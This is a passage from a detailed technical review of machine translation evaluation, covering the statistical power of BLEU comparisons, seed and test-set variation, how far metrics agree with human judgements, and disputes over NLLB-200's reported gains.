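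Marie and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that significance is independent of the size of the gap. Their altered outputs imitate a software fault, whereas gaps between real systems usually come from small differences in many sentences. In their tests on the 2020 WMT submissions, Volctrans was significantly better than a system 0.7 BLEU behind it, but did not differ significantly from one 0.3 BLEU ahead.

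### How small a gap can 3,000 sentences reveal?

A test can also miss a real improvement. Its statistical power is the probability that it detects a true gap of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated the power of BLEU comparisons by modeling how the BLEU gap changes when two systems swap their translations of one sentence.

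Each swap changes the gap between the systems by a small amount. Swapping all n sentences would reverse the gap, so the n changes must add up to about twice its size. In the model, a share P0 of the swaps has no effect. The rest follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and more extreme values than a normal distribution. Its scale is b0/n, so each sentence matters less as the test set grows. Card and colleagues fitted the two parameters to four pairs of English-to-German systems:

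| Systems, by year of training data | Test set | Sentences | Gap in BLEU | P0 | b0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, 2019 and 2018 | 2019 | 2,000 | 4.3 | 0.19 | 23.7 |
| Transformers, 2018 and 2016 | 2018 | 3,000 | 4.2 | 0.09 | 29.4 |
| Transformer, 2016, and convolutional network, 2017 | 2017 | 3,000 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 22.5 |
| Transformer, 2016, and convolutional network, 2014 | 2016 | 3,000 | 7.6 | 0.10 | 27.6 |

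P0 averages 0.125 and b0 averages 25.8, so with 3,000 sentences a typical swap moves the gap by a little under 0.01 BLEU. Card and colleagues simulated many test sets with these values and ran a randomization test on each. With 2,000 sentences, the test had about 75 percent power to detect a true gap of 1 BLEU.

They did not publish a formula for other cases, but one follows from the model. The variance of a Laplace distribution is twice the square of its scale. About n(1 − P0) swaps have an effect, so the variance of their sum is 2(1 − P0)b0²/n. The gap is half that sum, which divides the variance by four and gives

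standard deviation of the gap ≈ b0 × √( (1 − P0)/(2n) ).

For 2,000 sentences this is 0.38, which leads to 75 percent power for a gap of 1 BLEU, as in the simulation. For 3,000 sentences it is 0.31. A gap must be 1.96 standard deviations from zero to be significant at the 0.05 level, or 0.61 BLEU. The chance of reaching that depends on the true gap:

| True gap in BLEU | Chance of detecting it with 3,000 sentences |
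|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.87 | 80% |
| 1.0 | 89% |

These figures are calculated from the model, and Card and colleagues did not report them. They imply that a team whose method really adds 0.3 BLEU will usually fail to show it on newstest2014. Detecting a gap of 0.3 with 80 percent power would take about 25,000 sentences.

Low power also causes significant results to overstate the true gap. If the true gap is 0.3 and only gaps above 0.61 count as significant, every significant gain is at least twice the real one, and the average significant gain would be about 0.77. If authors publish only their significant results, the published gains will be exaggerated. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* gives a similar example in an appendix, comparing two classifiers on 500 examples. The power is 25 percent, and significant results overstate a true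 difference of 2 percentage points by a factor of 1.9.

Koehn's experiments provide an independent check on the model. He counted how often a known gap reached his 95 percent level in samples of 300 sentences. The last column gives the model's prediction for the same criterion:

| Systems, by source language | Gap on 30,000 sentences | Correctly found in samples of 300 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
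| Portuguese over Danish | 0.5 | 12% | 13% |
| Spanish over Portuguese | 1.5 | 60% | 45% |
| Danish over Greek | 1.6 | 48% | 49% |
| Spanish over Danish | 2.0 | 65% | 65% |
| Portuguese over Greek | 2.1 | 68% | 69% |
| German over Finnish | 2.4 | 91% | 79% |
| Greek over German | 2.7 | 97% | 86% |

The agreement is surprisingly good, given that Card and colleagues fitted the model to neural systems translating news. It is worst for the two weakest systems and for Spanish and Portuguese, which are closely related languages. Their systems probably produced similar English, which makes a gap easier to detect.

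### Similar systems and smaller thresholds

Similarity between two systems matters because a sentence they translate the same way adds no noise to the gap between their scores. In *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012) ran the paired bootstrap on pairs of the 31 systems submitted to a German–English task at WMT 2010, with 2,034 test sentences. Larger gaps generally had smaller p-values, but pairs of systems from the same research group reached significance with smaller gaps than pairs from different groups.

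They also looked for a BLEU gain that would usually be significant. Among pairs with p-values between 0.04 and 0.06, 95 percent had gains below 0.28 BLEU for related systems and 0.37 for unrelated ones, so they used these values as thresholds. Both are lower than the half point that researchers commonly used as a rule of thumb.

These thresholds are well below what the Card model predicts. A gain of 0.37 with a one-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.22 on 2,034 sentences, or 0.19 on 3,000. The same conversion for related systems gives 0.14. The figures for a test set of 3,000 sentences are then:

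| Pair of systems | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance of detecting a true gap of 0.3 | Gap needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Card and colleagues' four pairs | 0.31 | 16% | 0.87 |
| Unrelated systems, WMT 2010 | 0.19 | 37% | 0.52 |
| Related systems, WMT 2010 | 0.14 | 57% | 0.39 |

The last two rows are rough conversions and are probably somewhat pessimistic, because the thresholds come from the upper end of the borderline gains. Card and colleagues' pairs differed in training data or design, and three of them were more than 4 BLEU apart. A baseline and the same network with one small change may be more like the related systems of 2010. Even if so, a test on newstest2014 would miss a true gain of 0.3 BLEU nearly half the time.

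DynamicConv leads the copied score of 29.3 by 0.4 BLEU. The two-sided p-value for that lead would be 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.31, and 0.03 with one of 0.19. Finding out which standard deviation is closer requires both sets of translations. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues warned that their "simple thresholds are not a replacement for significance tests" (quoted in 2021 slides by TALEP, a French language-processing group). The thresholds also apply only to the test set they were computed on. A larger test set would lower them, and noisier text could raise them.

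*Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) compares language models on separate samples of 500 to 10,000 sentences from parallel text collected on the web. Some findings from the small samples reversed in the larger ones, and the paper recommends at least 2,500 sentences for a stable ranking. The gap between two systems can still change above that size. For Hausa, Claude Sonnet 4 led GPT-4o Mini by 1.56 BLEU on 2,500 sentences but by only 0.41 on 10,000. The smaller lead was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Noisy references may have added to the instability, since a check of 50 pairs found text in the wrong language and corrupted characters, particularly in Fongbe.

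### Two trained networks or two methods

A significant result for two single networks does not show that the new method works. Both tests take the translations as given and check whether the gap could come from the choice of sentences or from chance differences between interchangeable outputs. If a team trains the same system with two seeds, one network may translate slightly better than the other, and a large enough test set will make that difference significant. The test is then correct about the networks, even though the method is the same. Card and colleagues limited their analysis to trained models because papers reported too little about variation between runs to extend it to training methods.

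For a claim about a method, the variation between seeds has to be added to the variation between test sentences. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 BLEU, the gap between two of them has one of 0.28. Adding this to the 0.31 from the choice of sentences gives at most

√(0.28² + 0.31²) = 0.42.

Some seeds do well only on these particular sentences, and the sum counts that part of the variation twice, so the true total lies between 0.31 and 0.42. At 0.42, a comparison of single runs would need a true gap of about 1.2 BLEU to reach 80 percent power.

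A two-level bootstrap accounts for variation from both training seeds and test sentences. The team trains each system with several seeds and translates the test set with every trained model. For each draw, the program samples runs of each system at random, with replacement, and then resamples the test sentences, using the same sentences for every run. It averages the BLEU scores of each system's runs and records the gap between the systems. The team can then calculate a p-value from these gaps as in the ordinary bootstrap.

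This method needs more than a few runs. With three runs of each system, it underestimates the variance between seeds by a third on average. Another option is to shuffle whole runs between the systems instead of single sentences. This tests for an effect beyond seed variation on this one test set. But six runs can be assigned to the two systems, three to each, in only 20 ways, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.10. With four runs of each system, it can reach 0.03.

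### One test set, many papers

Koehn advised researchers not to use the same test set repeatedly, but papers have reported results on newstest2014 for more than a decade. Riezler and Maxwell give the basic calculation. If each of k independent comparisons has a probability p of a false positive, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Comparing each pair of 15 systems takes 105 tests. At the usual significance level of 0.05, the formula 1 − (1 − 0.05)^105 gives a 99.5 percent chance of at least one false positive. Researchers can compensate by using a stricter level for each test. For five comparisons, a level of 0.015 keeps the chance of at least one false positive at about 7 percent.

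Correcting for multiple tests is harder across papers than within one. If 20 teams each test a change that has no effect, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one finds a significant gain. This estimate is rough because the teams use the same test sentences, so their results are not independent. Teams that find no gain may never publish, so readers can't tell how many teams tried.

Reusing the test set also inflates the record score. Suppose 20 equally good systems are tested on newstest2014, and the gap between any two has a standard deviation of 0.31 BLEU. The highest score will be about 0.4 above the average, just because that system happens to suit these sentences. Rerunning the winning network won't show that its lead was luck, since it will produce the same translations and the same score. Researchers need to test it on new sentences to see whether the lead persists.

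In practice the damage may be limited for large gaps. SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering benchmark, has a public validation set that developers can tune on freely and a hidden test set. Across 144 systems, Card and colleagues found a correlation above 0.99 between the score differences on the two sets. Large differences dominate such a correlation, so it is weak evidence about small ones. They also compared each new submission with the previous best. In 19 cases, the lead on the validation set was large enough to give a test at least 80 percent power, and 14 of those submissions made a significant gain on the hidden set. Only three of the other 124 submissions did.

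Even an untouched test set covers only one kind of text. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested how much this matters for grammatical parsers. When the test sentences were a random sample from a large collection and the p-value was near 0.05, the parser that scored higher on the sample was also better on the whole collection in 92 percent of cases. For pairs of parsers with similar p-values on one section of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same parser scored higher on two other sections in 83 and 71 percent of cases, but in only 48 percent on the Brown corpus, a collection of many kinds of writing. Translation may behave differently, but a significant gain on news from 2014 does not guarantee a gain on talks or legal documents.

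O'Connor (2018), in *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)*, lists problems that can matter a great deal but that researchers have no models for, including reusing a test set across papers, tuning on the test set, and leaving failed experiments unpublished.

### Objections to p-value thresholds

*Statistical significance testing* advises against relying on significance tests for automatic translation scores. It recommends checking that gains exceed the standard deviation between training runs or, ideally, using human evaluation. But a gain can exceed that standard deviation and still depend on the choice of test sentences.

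The blog post *p-values, CDF's, NLP etc* objects that a significance test only checks whether the observed gap has the right sign, not whether it is large enough to matter. The post prefers standard errors and confidence intervals, which show the likely size of the gap. These work well for translation if researchers compute them for the gap itself rather than for each system. For example, an observed gap of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.19 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.03 to 0.77. Readers can see from this interval that the gain is probably positive but its size is very uncertain, which they could not learn from the word "significant".

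The post also argues that the curves Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues found follow from elementary statistics, since the standard error depends on the size of the test set and the variation between sentences. Berg-Kirkpatrick replied in a comment that each pair of systems has its own variation, so it was not obvious in advance that the pairs would fall near a common curve. They did, which suggests that test-set size mattered more than differences between pairs. The reply supports using rough thresholds for a particular test set, but not a single threshold for all test sets.

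A third complaint is that p-values are unstable. In *What's in a p-value in NLP?*, Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues (2014) found that significance results under the field's usual standards were unreliable and sensitive to sample size and sentence length. Authors can also test several metrics and report only the one that gives a significant result. TALEP's slides therefore recommend reporting significance for every data set and metric. Among the 2020 systems that Marie and colleagues tested, one Japanese-to-English system beat another by a significant 1.1 BLEU points, but the two did not differ significantly in chrF.

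Card and colleagues accept that significance testing has flaws but consider it premature to abandon it. Most authors already argue as if they had run a test, since they assume equal performance by default and then claim that the new system differs. Those who skip the test make the same kind of decision by looking at the gap. Marie and colleagues call significance testing "one of the most cost-effective tools" for checking a difference between two scores. Once a team has both sets of translations, the test takes almost no computation compared with training.

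The case for significance testing is weaker when researchers treat 0.05 as a strict cutoff for whether a gain is real. With 16 percent power, a test will usually miss a true gain of 0.3 BLEU, so a non-significant result is little evidence that the method fails. Calculating the power afterwards from the observed gap doesn't help, because it only restates the p-value. For example, a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always appears to have about 50 percent power. Card and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a plausible gap and calculating the power before the evaluation. A team hoping to gain 0.3 BLEU on newstest2014 would then have a reason to find a larger test set.

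## Whether small score gaps reflect better translations

A gap of 0.3 BLEU can pass every check on scoring, training and statistics even if readers would find the translations no better. A system's score can rise because its wording is closer to the reference, even where readers would have accepted the other wording too. To find out whether a higher score means better translations, researchers have to ask people to judge them. WMT and some companies have collected such judgements for thousands of systems, so researchers can check how often people prefer the higher-scoring system when the BLEU gap is a given size.

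### Human judgements at WMT 2019

*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) used the human ratings from the 2019 WMT evaluation. Annotators had scored each translation from 0 to 100 for how well it conveyed the meaning of the source or the reference, a method called direct assessment. A system's score was the average of its ratings, adjusted for how generously each annotator scored. Most systems received between 1,500 and 2,500 ratings, except in languages with few available annotators.

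The team compared all 1,362 pairs of systems that translated in the same direction. They grouped the pairs by the size of the BLEU gap and ran a significance test on the human ratings of each pair.

| BLEU gap | Result of the human ratings |
|---|---|
| Not statistically significant | One system significantly better in about half of the pairs |
| Significant, up to 3 points | No significant difference in more than half of the pairs |
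| 3 to 5 points | No significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs |

Most papers at the time reported gains of 1 to 2 BLEU. Mathur and colleagues concluded that people judged a gap of this size to be a true improvement only about half the time. They found the same pattern when they considered only neural systems submitted by researchers.

BLEU also missed real differences, as the first row shows. To accept only meaningful gains, a conference would have to require a far larger BLEU gap than most papers report. A threshold low enough to avoid rejecting good ideas would exclude almost no papers. Other metrics help only in part. chrF and two neural metrics made fewer errors than BLEU, but more than half of each metric's errors were common to all five metrics in the comparison.

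### Why BLEU had looked reliable

For years, WMT assessed metrics by their Pearson correlation with human scores across all systems in one translation direction. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores lie on a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. BLEU's correlation for English to German in 2019 was 0.97, so it seems to agree closely with human scores.

Two of the 22 English-to-German systems were much worse than the rest. Almost any metric scores a terrible system below a good one, so a few terrible systems can produce a high correlation by themselves. Without those two systems, BLEU's correlation fell to 0.81. From English to Kazakh, removing two outliers lowered it from 0.85 to 0.58. The correlation fell most for YiSi-2, a neural metric that compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference. Its English-to-German correlation dropped from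 0.92 to −0.01, so it could not rank the ordinary systems.

To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues measured each system's distance from the median human score, because an extreme value distorts the mean and the standard deviation:

z = (score − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median).

"Tangled up in BLEU" removed systems with a z above 2.5 or below −2.5, where z is a system's score minus the median score, divided by 1.483 times the median distance from that median. If five systems score 40, 70, 72, 73 and 75, the median is 72 and the median distance from it is 2. The worst system then has a z of −10.8, and the others stay within about 1 of zero.

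Removing outliers sometimes raises BLEU's correlation with human scores. For Gujarati to English, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 because the outlier's BLEU score had been too high. Correlations are also unstable when they cover only a few similar systems. For German to English, BLEU agreed perfectly with human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation for the top four was −1.

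### Agreement on pairs of systems

Researchers usually want to know which of two systems is better, and a correlation doesn't show this. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann et al., 2021) therefore measured pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs in which a metric and human ratings give the same system the higher score. The Microsoft team had 2.3 million ratings of 4,380 systems, covering 101 languages. Paid bilingual annotators had rated about 500 sentences per comparison against the source text, without seeing a reference translation.

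Over all 3,344 pairs, accuracy was 74.6 percent for BLEU, 75.6 percent for chrF and 83.4 percent for COMET. Human ratings differed significantly in only 1,717 pairs, and on those accuracy was 88.2 percent for BLEU and 96.5 percent for COMET. In 203 of those 1,717 pairs, BLEU gave the higher score to the system that people had rated significantly worse. The median BLEU gap in those 203 pairs was 1.3 points, more than three times DynamicConv's record-setting lead.

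Ignoring pairs whose BLEU scores did not differ significantly raised accuracy to 83.4 percent. But people had seen a significant difference in 27.4 percent of the discarded pairs.

### What 0.3, 1 and 2 BLEU are worth

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, extended the Microsoft collection to 6,530 pairs and calculated accuracy separately for each size of gap. For a gap of 1 BLEU, for example, they took the 300 pairs with gaps closest to 1 and counted how often the human ratings favoured the same system as BLEU. They then fitted a smooth curve to the results:

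expected agreement = φ1 / (1 + exp(−φ2 × gap)).

The first parameter, φ1, is the highest agreement the metric can reach, and φ2 sets how quickly agreement rises with the gap. These are some of the resulting thresholds, with COMET scores on a scale of 0 to 100. CometKiwi is a version of COMET that needs no reference translation.

| Expected agreement with people | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | CometKiwi-22 |
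|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 65% | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 90% | never | 3.05 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The BLEU thresholds imply that agreement with human preferences reaches at most about 89 percent. On the same curve, a gap of 0.3 BLEU corresponds to 51 percent agreement, 0.4 to 53 percent, 1 to 64 percent and 2 to 77 percent. A lead of 0.3 or 0.4 is therefore almost no help in predicting which system people would prefer.

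The curve is an approximation. At a gap of zero it gives half its ceiling, or about 44 percent for BLEU, when it should give 50 percent. The true figure for 0.3 BLEU is therefore probably a little above 51 percent. For larger gaps the curve may overestimate agreement, since the observed agreement reached 80 percent only at about 3.5 BLEU.

Errors in the human ratings also lower the measured agreement. Suppose that BLEU picks the truly better system with probability a, that the human ratings do so with probability h, and that their errors are independent. They then agree with probability

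a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h).

If the human ratings are right 80 percent of the time, 64 percent agreement means that BLEU is right 73 percent of the time, and 51 percent agreement means that it is right only 52 percent of the time. If the ratings are right just 60 percent of the time, 51 percent agreement means that BLEU is right 55 percent of the time. Noisy ratings therefore can't explain the low agreement at a gap of 0.3 BLEU.

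### Versions of one system and unrelated systems

These averages combine two different situations. When one group compared a baseline with its own improved version, a gain of 2 BLEU matched the human preference about 90 percent of the time. When the systems came from different teams, it matched only about 55 percent of the time. Two versions of one system share a style and many of their errors, so a difference in BLEU is more likely to come from the improvement. Unrelated systems word their translations differently, and the one closer to the reference's wording gets a higher score even if the other is just as good. Kocmi and colleagues (2024) conclude that nobody should use BLEU or chrF to compare unrelated systems, but tables of copied scores usually make that comparison. CometKiwi worked about equally well in both situations.

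The 90 percent figure probably overstates BLEU's accuracy, because Microsoft's developers used BLEU to decide which new versions to send to human annotators. Kocmi and colleagues (2021) examined this problem in their earlier data, using pairs with a significant human preference. BLEU matched the human preference in 99.4 percent of comparisons between an old and a new Microsoft system, slightly more than COMET's 98.1 percent. On comparisons with other companies' systems, BLEU dropped to 90.7 percent while COMET stayed at 98.4 percent. The team took this as indirect evidence that they had rejected better models because of lower BLEU scores. They also acknowledged that the versions selected using BLEU might be easy for any metric to judge.

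This kind of screening can make even a useless metric look accurate. If 85 percent of a team's new versions are real improvements, a metric that picked versions at random would match human judgments on about 85 percent of its picks. BLEU is still likely to be more reliable for comparing versions of one system than for comparing unrelated systems, but these data can't show how much more.

### Gaps that people notice

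An agreement figure counts every human preference, including those too small to be statistically significant. *Beyond Correlation* (Lo, Knowles and Goutte, 2023) instead estimates how likely human ratings are to differ significantly for a given metric gap. It uses WMT data from 2019 to 2022 and includes only system pairs with at least 250 sentences that annotators rated for both systems.

| BLEU gap | Chance of a significant difference in human ratings |
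|---|---|
| 1.2 | 50% |
| 2.0 | 56% |
| 5.0 | 70% |
| 5.5 | 80% |
| 10.0 | 91% |

The 56 percent for 2 BLEU is lower than the 77 percent from the Microsoft data mainly because the test is stricter. The 56 percent also depends on how many ratings WMT collected, since more ratings would make smaller differences significant. Lo and colleagues describe their figures as the chance that people agree with the metric's ranking, but Kocmi and colleagues (2024) object that the method ignores which system people preferred. If they are right, the 56 percent includes cases in which people preferred the system with the lower BLEU score.

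The thresholds also vary widely. For an 80 percent chance that human ratings would differ significantly, translation into English needed a gap of 8.0 BLEU, while a group of languages including German, French and Czech needed 3.6. In the 2022 data, the figure was 10 for news and 23 for online shopping texts. The overall threshold was 5.5 with direct assessment but 12.9 with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators mark each error and its severity. The Microsoft data, by contrast, showed little difference between translation into and out of English. A reviewer therefore can't use 2 BLEU, or any other single number, as a general standard for a noticeable improvement.

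### Newer systems and noisier rankings

BLEU's agreement with human judgments has fallen as systems have improved. In the Microsoft data, its accuracy was 73.9 percent for comparisons from 2019 to 2021 but 61.3 percent for 2022 and 2023. CometKiwi's fell from 84.3 to 74.5 percent. Kocmi and colleagues (2024) suggest this is because newer systems are closer in quality, but their later data also include more kinds of text and a different rating method. Almost none of the systems were large language models, so the thresholds may not hold for the systems people use now.

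Human rankings also become unreliable when systems are this close. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators reassess English-to-Russian translations of 497 passages from the 2024 WMT evaluation. Each passage had seven machine translations and one human translation. The translators marked errors, rated their severity on a five-point scale, and scored accuracy and fluency separately. A second group, who had good English but were not required to have translation training, followed the original WMT method.

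| Annotators | Median time per translation | Errors found per translation | Groups of significantly different systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original WMT annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 |
| Second group, same method | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 6 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 7 |

The original ratings grouped seven of the eight translations together. The second group of annotators separated the translations almost as well as the professionals did, so the choice of annotators and the time they spent apparently mattered more than the new rating method.

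The order also changed. The human translation moved from third place in the original ratings to first in the professionals' ratings, and Unbabel's system fell from second to fourth. Only 3 of the 28 pairs switched order, but all three were among the six pairs formed by the top four. If the professionals' ranking is correct, a metric that matched the original ranking perfectly would have ordered only half of those six pairs correctly. The professionals' ranking is not certain, since the second group also disagreed with it on three pairs. The results cover one language direction, and most of the team worked at Yandex, whose system was among those compared, although it placed fifth in both the original and the professionals' rankings.

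Teams can measure part of this noise in their own evaluations. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes re-ranking the systems on random subsets of 10 to 90 percent of the data and checking how closely each ranking matches the one from the full data. If the top two systems keep swapping ranks, the human evaluation can't show whether a metric ranked them correctly.

People can also disagree because "better" has more than one meaning. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) divided the errors in WMT's 2023 and 2024 MQM data into adequacy errors, which affect the meaning, and fluency errors, which affect how natural the text sounds. In 133 of 463 system pairs, or 29 percent, one system was better on adequacy and the other on fluency. The combined score agreed with the adequacy ranking in 96 percent of pairs on average, and with the fluency ranking in 76 percent.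 A reader who cares mostly about style could reasonably prefer the system that WMT ranked lower.

### Are small gaps meaningless?

Reiter, in *Small differences in BLEU are meaningless*, used the work of Mathur and colleagues to argue that papers should not claim a new state of the art based on a small BLEU gain. In his reading, a lead of 1 to 2 BLEU gives only a 50 percent chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring system, and a lead of 3 to 5 gives a 75 percent chance. He estimated from the graphs in Mathur and colleagues' paper that 95 percent confidence would require a lead of about 10 points. Lo and colleagues later arrived at a similar figure, 12.9, for a significant difference in human judgments.

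The original finding is more favourable to BLEU than Reiter's summary, which makes a lead of 1 to 2 points sound like a coin toss. Mathur and colleagues counted a true improvement only when the human ratings differed significantly, so the other half of the pairs includes many in which people found no clear difference, as well as pairs in which they preferred the lower-scoring system. If two systems were equally good, a significant preference for one particular system would occur only about one time in 40. A lead of 1 to 2 BLEU is therefore some evidence of better translation, though weak. Reiter's description is accurate for a lead of 0.3.

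A reader of the post replied that small gains can matter because they accumulate. In a series of systems from A to Z, Z may be provably better than A even if no system is provably better than the one before it. If conferences insisted on a significant gain at every step, many useful ideas might never be published. Ten gains of 0.3 would add up to 3 BLEU, which corresponds to about 84 percent agreement with human judgments on the Microsoft curve. This assumes that each gain is real and remains when combined with the others.

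### Do small gains add up?

Denkowski and Neubig published scores for several techniques both separately and together. The table compares the sum of the separate gains with the combined gain, both measured from their weak baseline. All scores are averages over three runs. "Restarts" means resuming training at a lower learning rate after the model stops improving.

| Techniques | French, sum of separate gains | French, combined gain | Czech, sum of separate gains | Czech, combined gain |
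|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE and restarts | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| BPE, restarts and dropout | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| BPE, restarts and lexicon bias | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| BPE, restarts and bootstrapping | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The combined gain is often as large as the sum of the separate gains, and for English-to-French translation, BPE and restarts together gained more than that sum. But a system can improve overall even if one of its techniques contributes nothing. The French system with dropout and the Czech system with lexicon bias both scored lower than the same systems with only BPE and restarts. The experiments also never combined dropout, lexicon bias and bootstrapping, so they don't show whether a long series of small gains adds up.

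Chen and colleagues provide better evidence that gains can accumulate. They removed several techniques from their improved recurrent network one at a time and found that each still helped in the finished system. Readers can't confirm this from a results table with one score per paper.

Successive records on a benchmark don't necessarily build on each other's improvements either. On WMT14 English to German, Ott and colleagues beat the record of a modified Transformer without using its modification, and the next record came from DynamicConv, which replaced self-attention altogether.

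Some research questions don't depend on whether readers notice a gain. Fonollosa and colleagues' network scored 0.4 BLEU higher when each word could attend only to its neighbours. If repeated runs confirm this result, it suggests that the network did not need to connect distant words to score well on this benchmark, even if the translations seem no better to a reader. To answer such a question, researchers need a controlled comparison more than a human evaluation, as long as they don't claim that the translations are better.

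For claims about quality, Reiter told the commenter that researchers should enter their systems in the WMT evaluation or copy its human rating procedure. That is sound advice for large gains, but an ordinary human evaluation may not detect small ones. Human ratings showed no significant difference in nearly half of Microsoft's pairs, and the original WMT ratings did not separate seven of the eight Russian translations. More careful ratings by professional translators did separate them, but at the median speed, these translators take about 420 hours to rate all eight versions of the 497 passages, compared with about 38 hours for the original annotators.

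## Claims by multilingual systems and language models

Multilingual systems and language models often score several BLEU points higher than the systems they are compared with, so chance variation from the random seed or the choice of test sentences is rarely the main concern. But the compared systems usually differ in both training data and training recipe, and the published gain is often an average over many languages.

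In 2022 Meta released NLLB-200, a single network that translates between 202 languages. Its paper, *No Language Left Behind* (2022), reports a 44 percent improvement over the previous state of the art on FLORES-101, a test set that contains the same sentences in 101 languages. The improvement was measured in spBLEU, which splits text in every language into subword pieces before counting matches, because some writing systems don't mark where words end. The strongest earlier system covering all 101 languages was DeltaLM.

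| Directions | Number | DeltaLM | NLLB-200 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From English | 100 | 26.6 | 34.0 | 28% |
| Into English | 100 | 33.2 | 41.2 | 24% |
| Between two other languages | 9,900 | 16.4 | 23.7 | 45% |
| All | 10,100 | 16.7 | 24.0 | 44% |

Only 2 percent of the directions involve English, so the overall average is almost the same as the average for pairs without English. For the 200 directions into or out of English, the gain is about 26 percent.

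Meta AI announced that scores had improved "by an average of 44 percent across all 10k directions". This is the percentage gain in the average score, though many readers will have taken it as the average of the percentage gains in each direction. If one direction improves from 40 to 44 and another from 2 to 4, the average score rises by 14 percent, while the average of the two percentage gains is 55. Percentage gains also look most impressive where the earlier system barely worked. From English to Hausa, NLLB-200 scored 33.6 and a fine-tuned version of Meta's previous multilingual model scored 4.0, a gain of 740 percent.

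The lead of 7.3 points is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of test sentences. FLORES-101 has only about 1,000 of them, but under Card and colleagues' model, the gap between two systems on a set that small still has a standard deviation of only about 0.5 BLEU. Averaging over 10,100 translation directions adds less certainty than it might seem, because all of them use the same sentences.

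### The dispute over the scores

Benjamin Marie, the first author of the survey of 769 papers, objected that Meta's team had compared scores computed in different ways. The 44 percent figure depends on DeltaLM's results, which the team copied from the FLORES-101 leaderboard. However, Meta's paper states that all spBLEU scores in this comparison use the tokenizer supplied with FLORES-101. If so, the objection does not affect the 44 percent figure.

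It matters more for the comparison on Indian languages, where the rival scores came from two tokenizers. One follows SacreBLEU's standard rules and the other was designed for Indian languages. The team scored NLLB-200 with both. These are some of the results for translation from English:

| Target language | NLLB-200, standard rules | NLLB-200, Indian tokenizer | IndicTrans, Indian tokenizer | Google Translate, Indian tokenizer |
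|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assamese | 7.9 | 11.7 | 6.9 | not available |
| Bengali | 19.4 | 22.1 | 20.3 | 23.7 |
| Hindi | 34.6 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 38.8 |
| Punjabi | 24.5 | 27.7 | 26.9 | 29.2 |
| Tamil | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 20.6 |

In Bengali, NLLB-200 leads IndicTrans, a system built for Indian languages, by 1.8 points when both use the same tokenizer. A reader who took NLLB-200's score from the wrong column would find it 0.9 points behind. The choice of tokenizer changes NLLB-200's score by 3.8 points in Assamese and not at all in Tamil.

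Google Translate scored higher than NLLB-200 from English into all ten Indian languages for which the paper reports Google's score, while NLLB-200 scored higher from those languages into English. The "previous state of the art" behind the 44 percent was therefore the best published research system with the same coverage, not the best translation available to users.

The results on older WMT test sets apparently contain a more obvious mistake. Since 2019, WMT has used different test sets for the two directions of a language pair, but Meta seems to have scored six directions out of English on the sets for translation into English. The paper gives NLLB-200 a score of 34.8 from English to Kazakh, against 16.9 for the best earlier system. A smaller version of NLLB-200, with 3.3 billion weights, scores 12.0 on the correct set. Size can't explain a difference of about 23 points, since the two versions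 differ by only 0.7 when translating from Kazakh to English. For Gujarati, the mistake lowered Meta's score. The paper reports 17.6, while the smaller model scores 27.1 on the correct set.

Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues published the work in *Nature* two years later as *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (2024). They repeated the 44 percent figure and again used the copied DeltaLM scores. Their abstract calls the 44 percent an "improvement in translation quality as measured by BLEU", although the table reports spBLEU. They also reported human ratings for 55 directions, averaging 4.26 on a five-point scale that gives meaning more weight than fluency. Those ratings suggest that many of the translations are good, but they don't test the lead over DeltaLM.

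### What produced the gain

Even a perfectly scored comparison with DeltaLM would not show why NLLB-200 is better. NLLB-200 has 54.5 billion weights, although it uses only a fraction of them for each word, and its training data contained more than 18 billion sentence pairs. Meta's experiments are more informative. For translation into English from languages with very little data, adding back-translated text and sentence pairs mined from the web raised chrF++ by 12.5 points. Introducing the languages in four phases, so that those with little data came later, raised it by 3.1 points for the same group. The two gains come from separate experiments, but they suggest that the new data mattered more than this change to the training method.

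A multilingual benchmark also depends on the quality of its references. When Meta expanded FLORES to 200 languages, it required independent raters to accept at least 90 percent of the translations for each language. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) had people check a later version, FLORES+, and reported in *Languages Still Left Behind* that many translations fell below that standard. BLEU rewards a system for matching a reference even when the reference is faulty. Faulty references lower every system's score without necessarily changing the ranking, but they can favour a system trained on text with the same faults.

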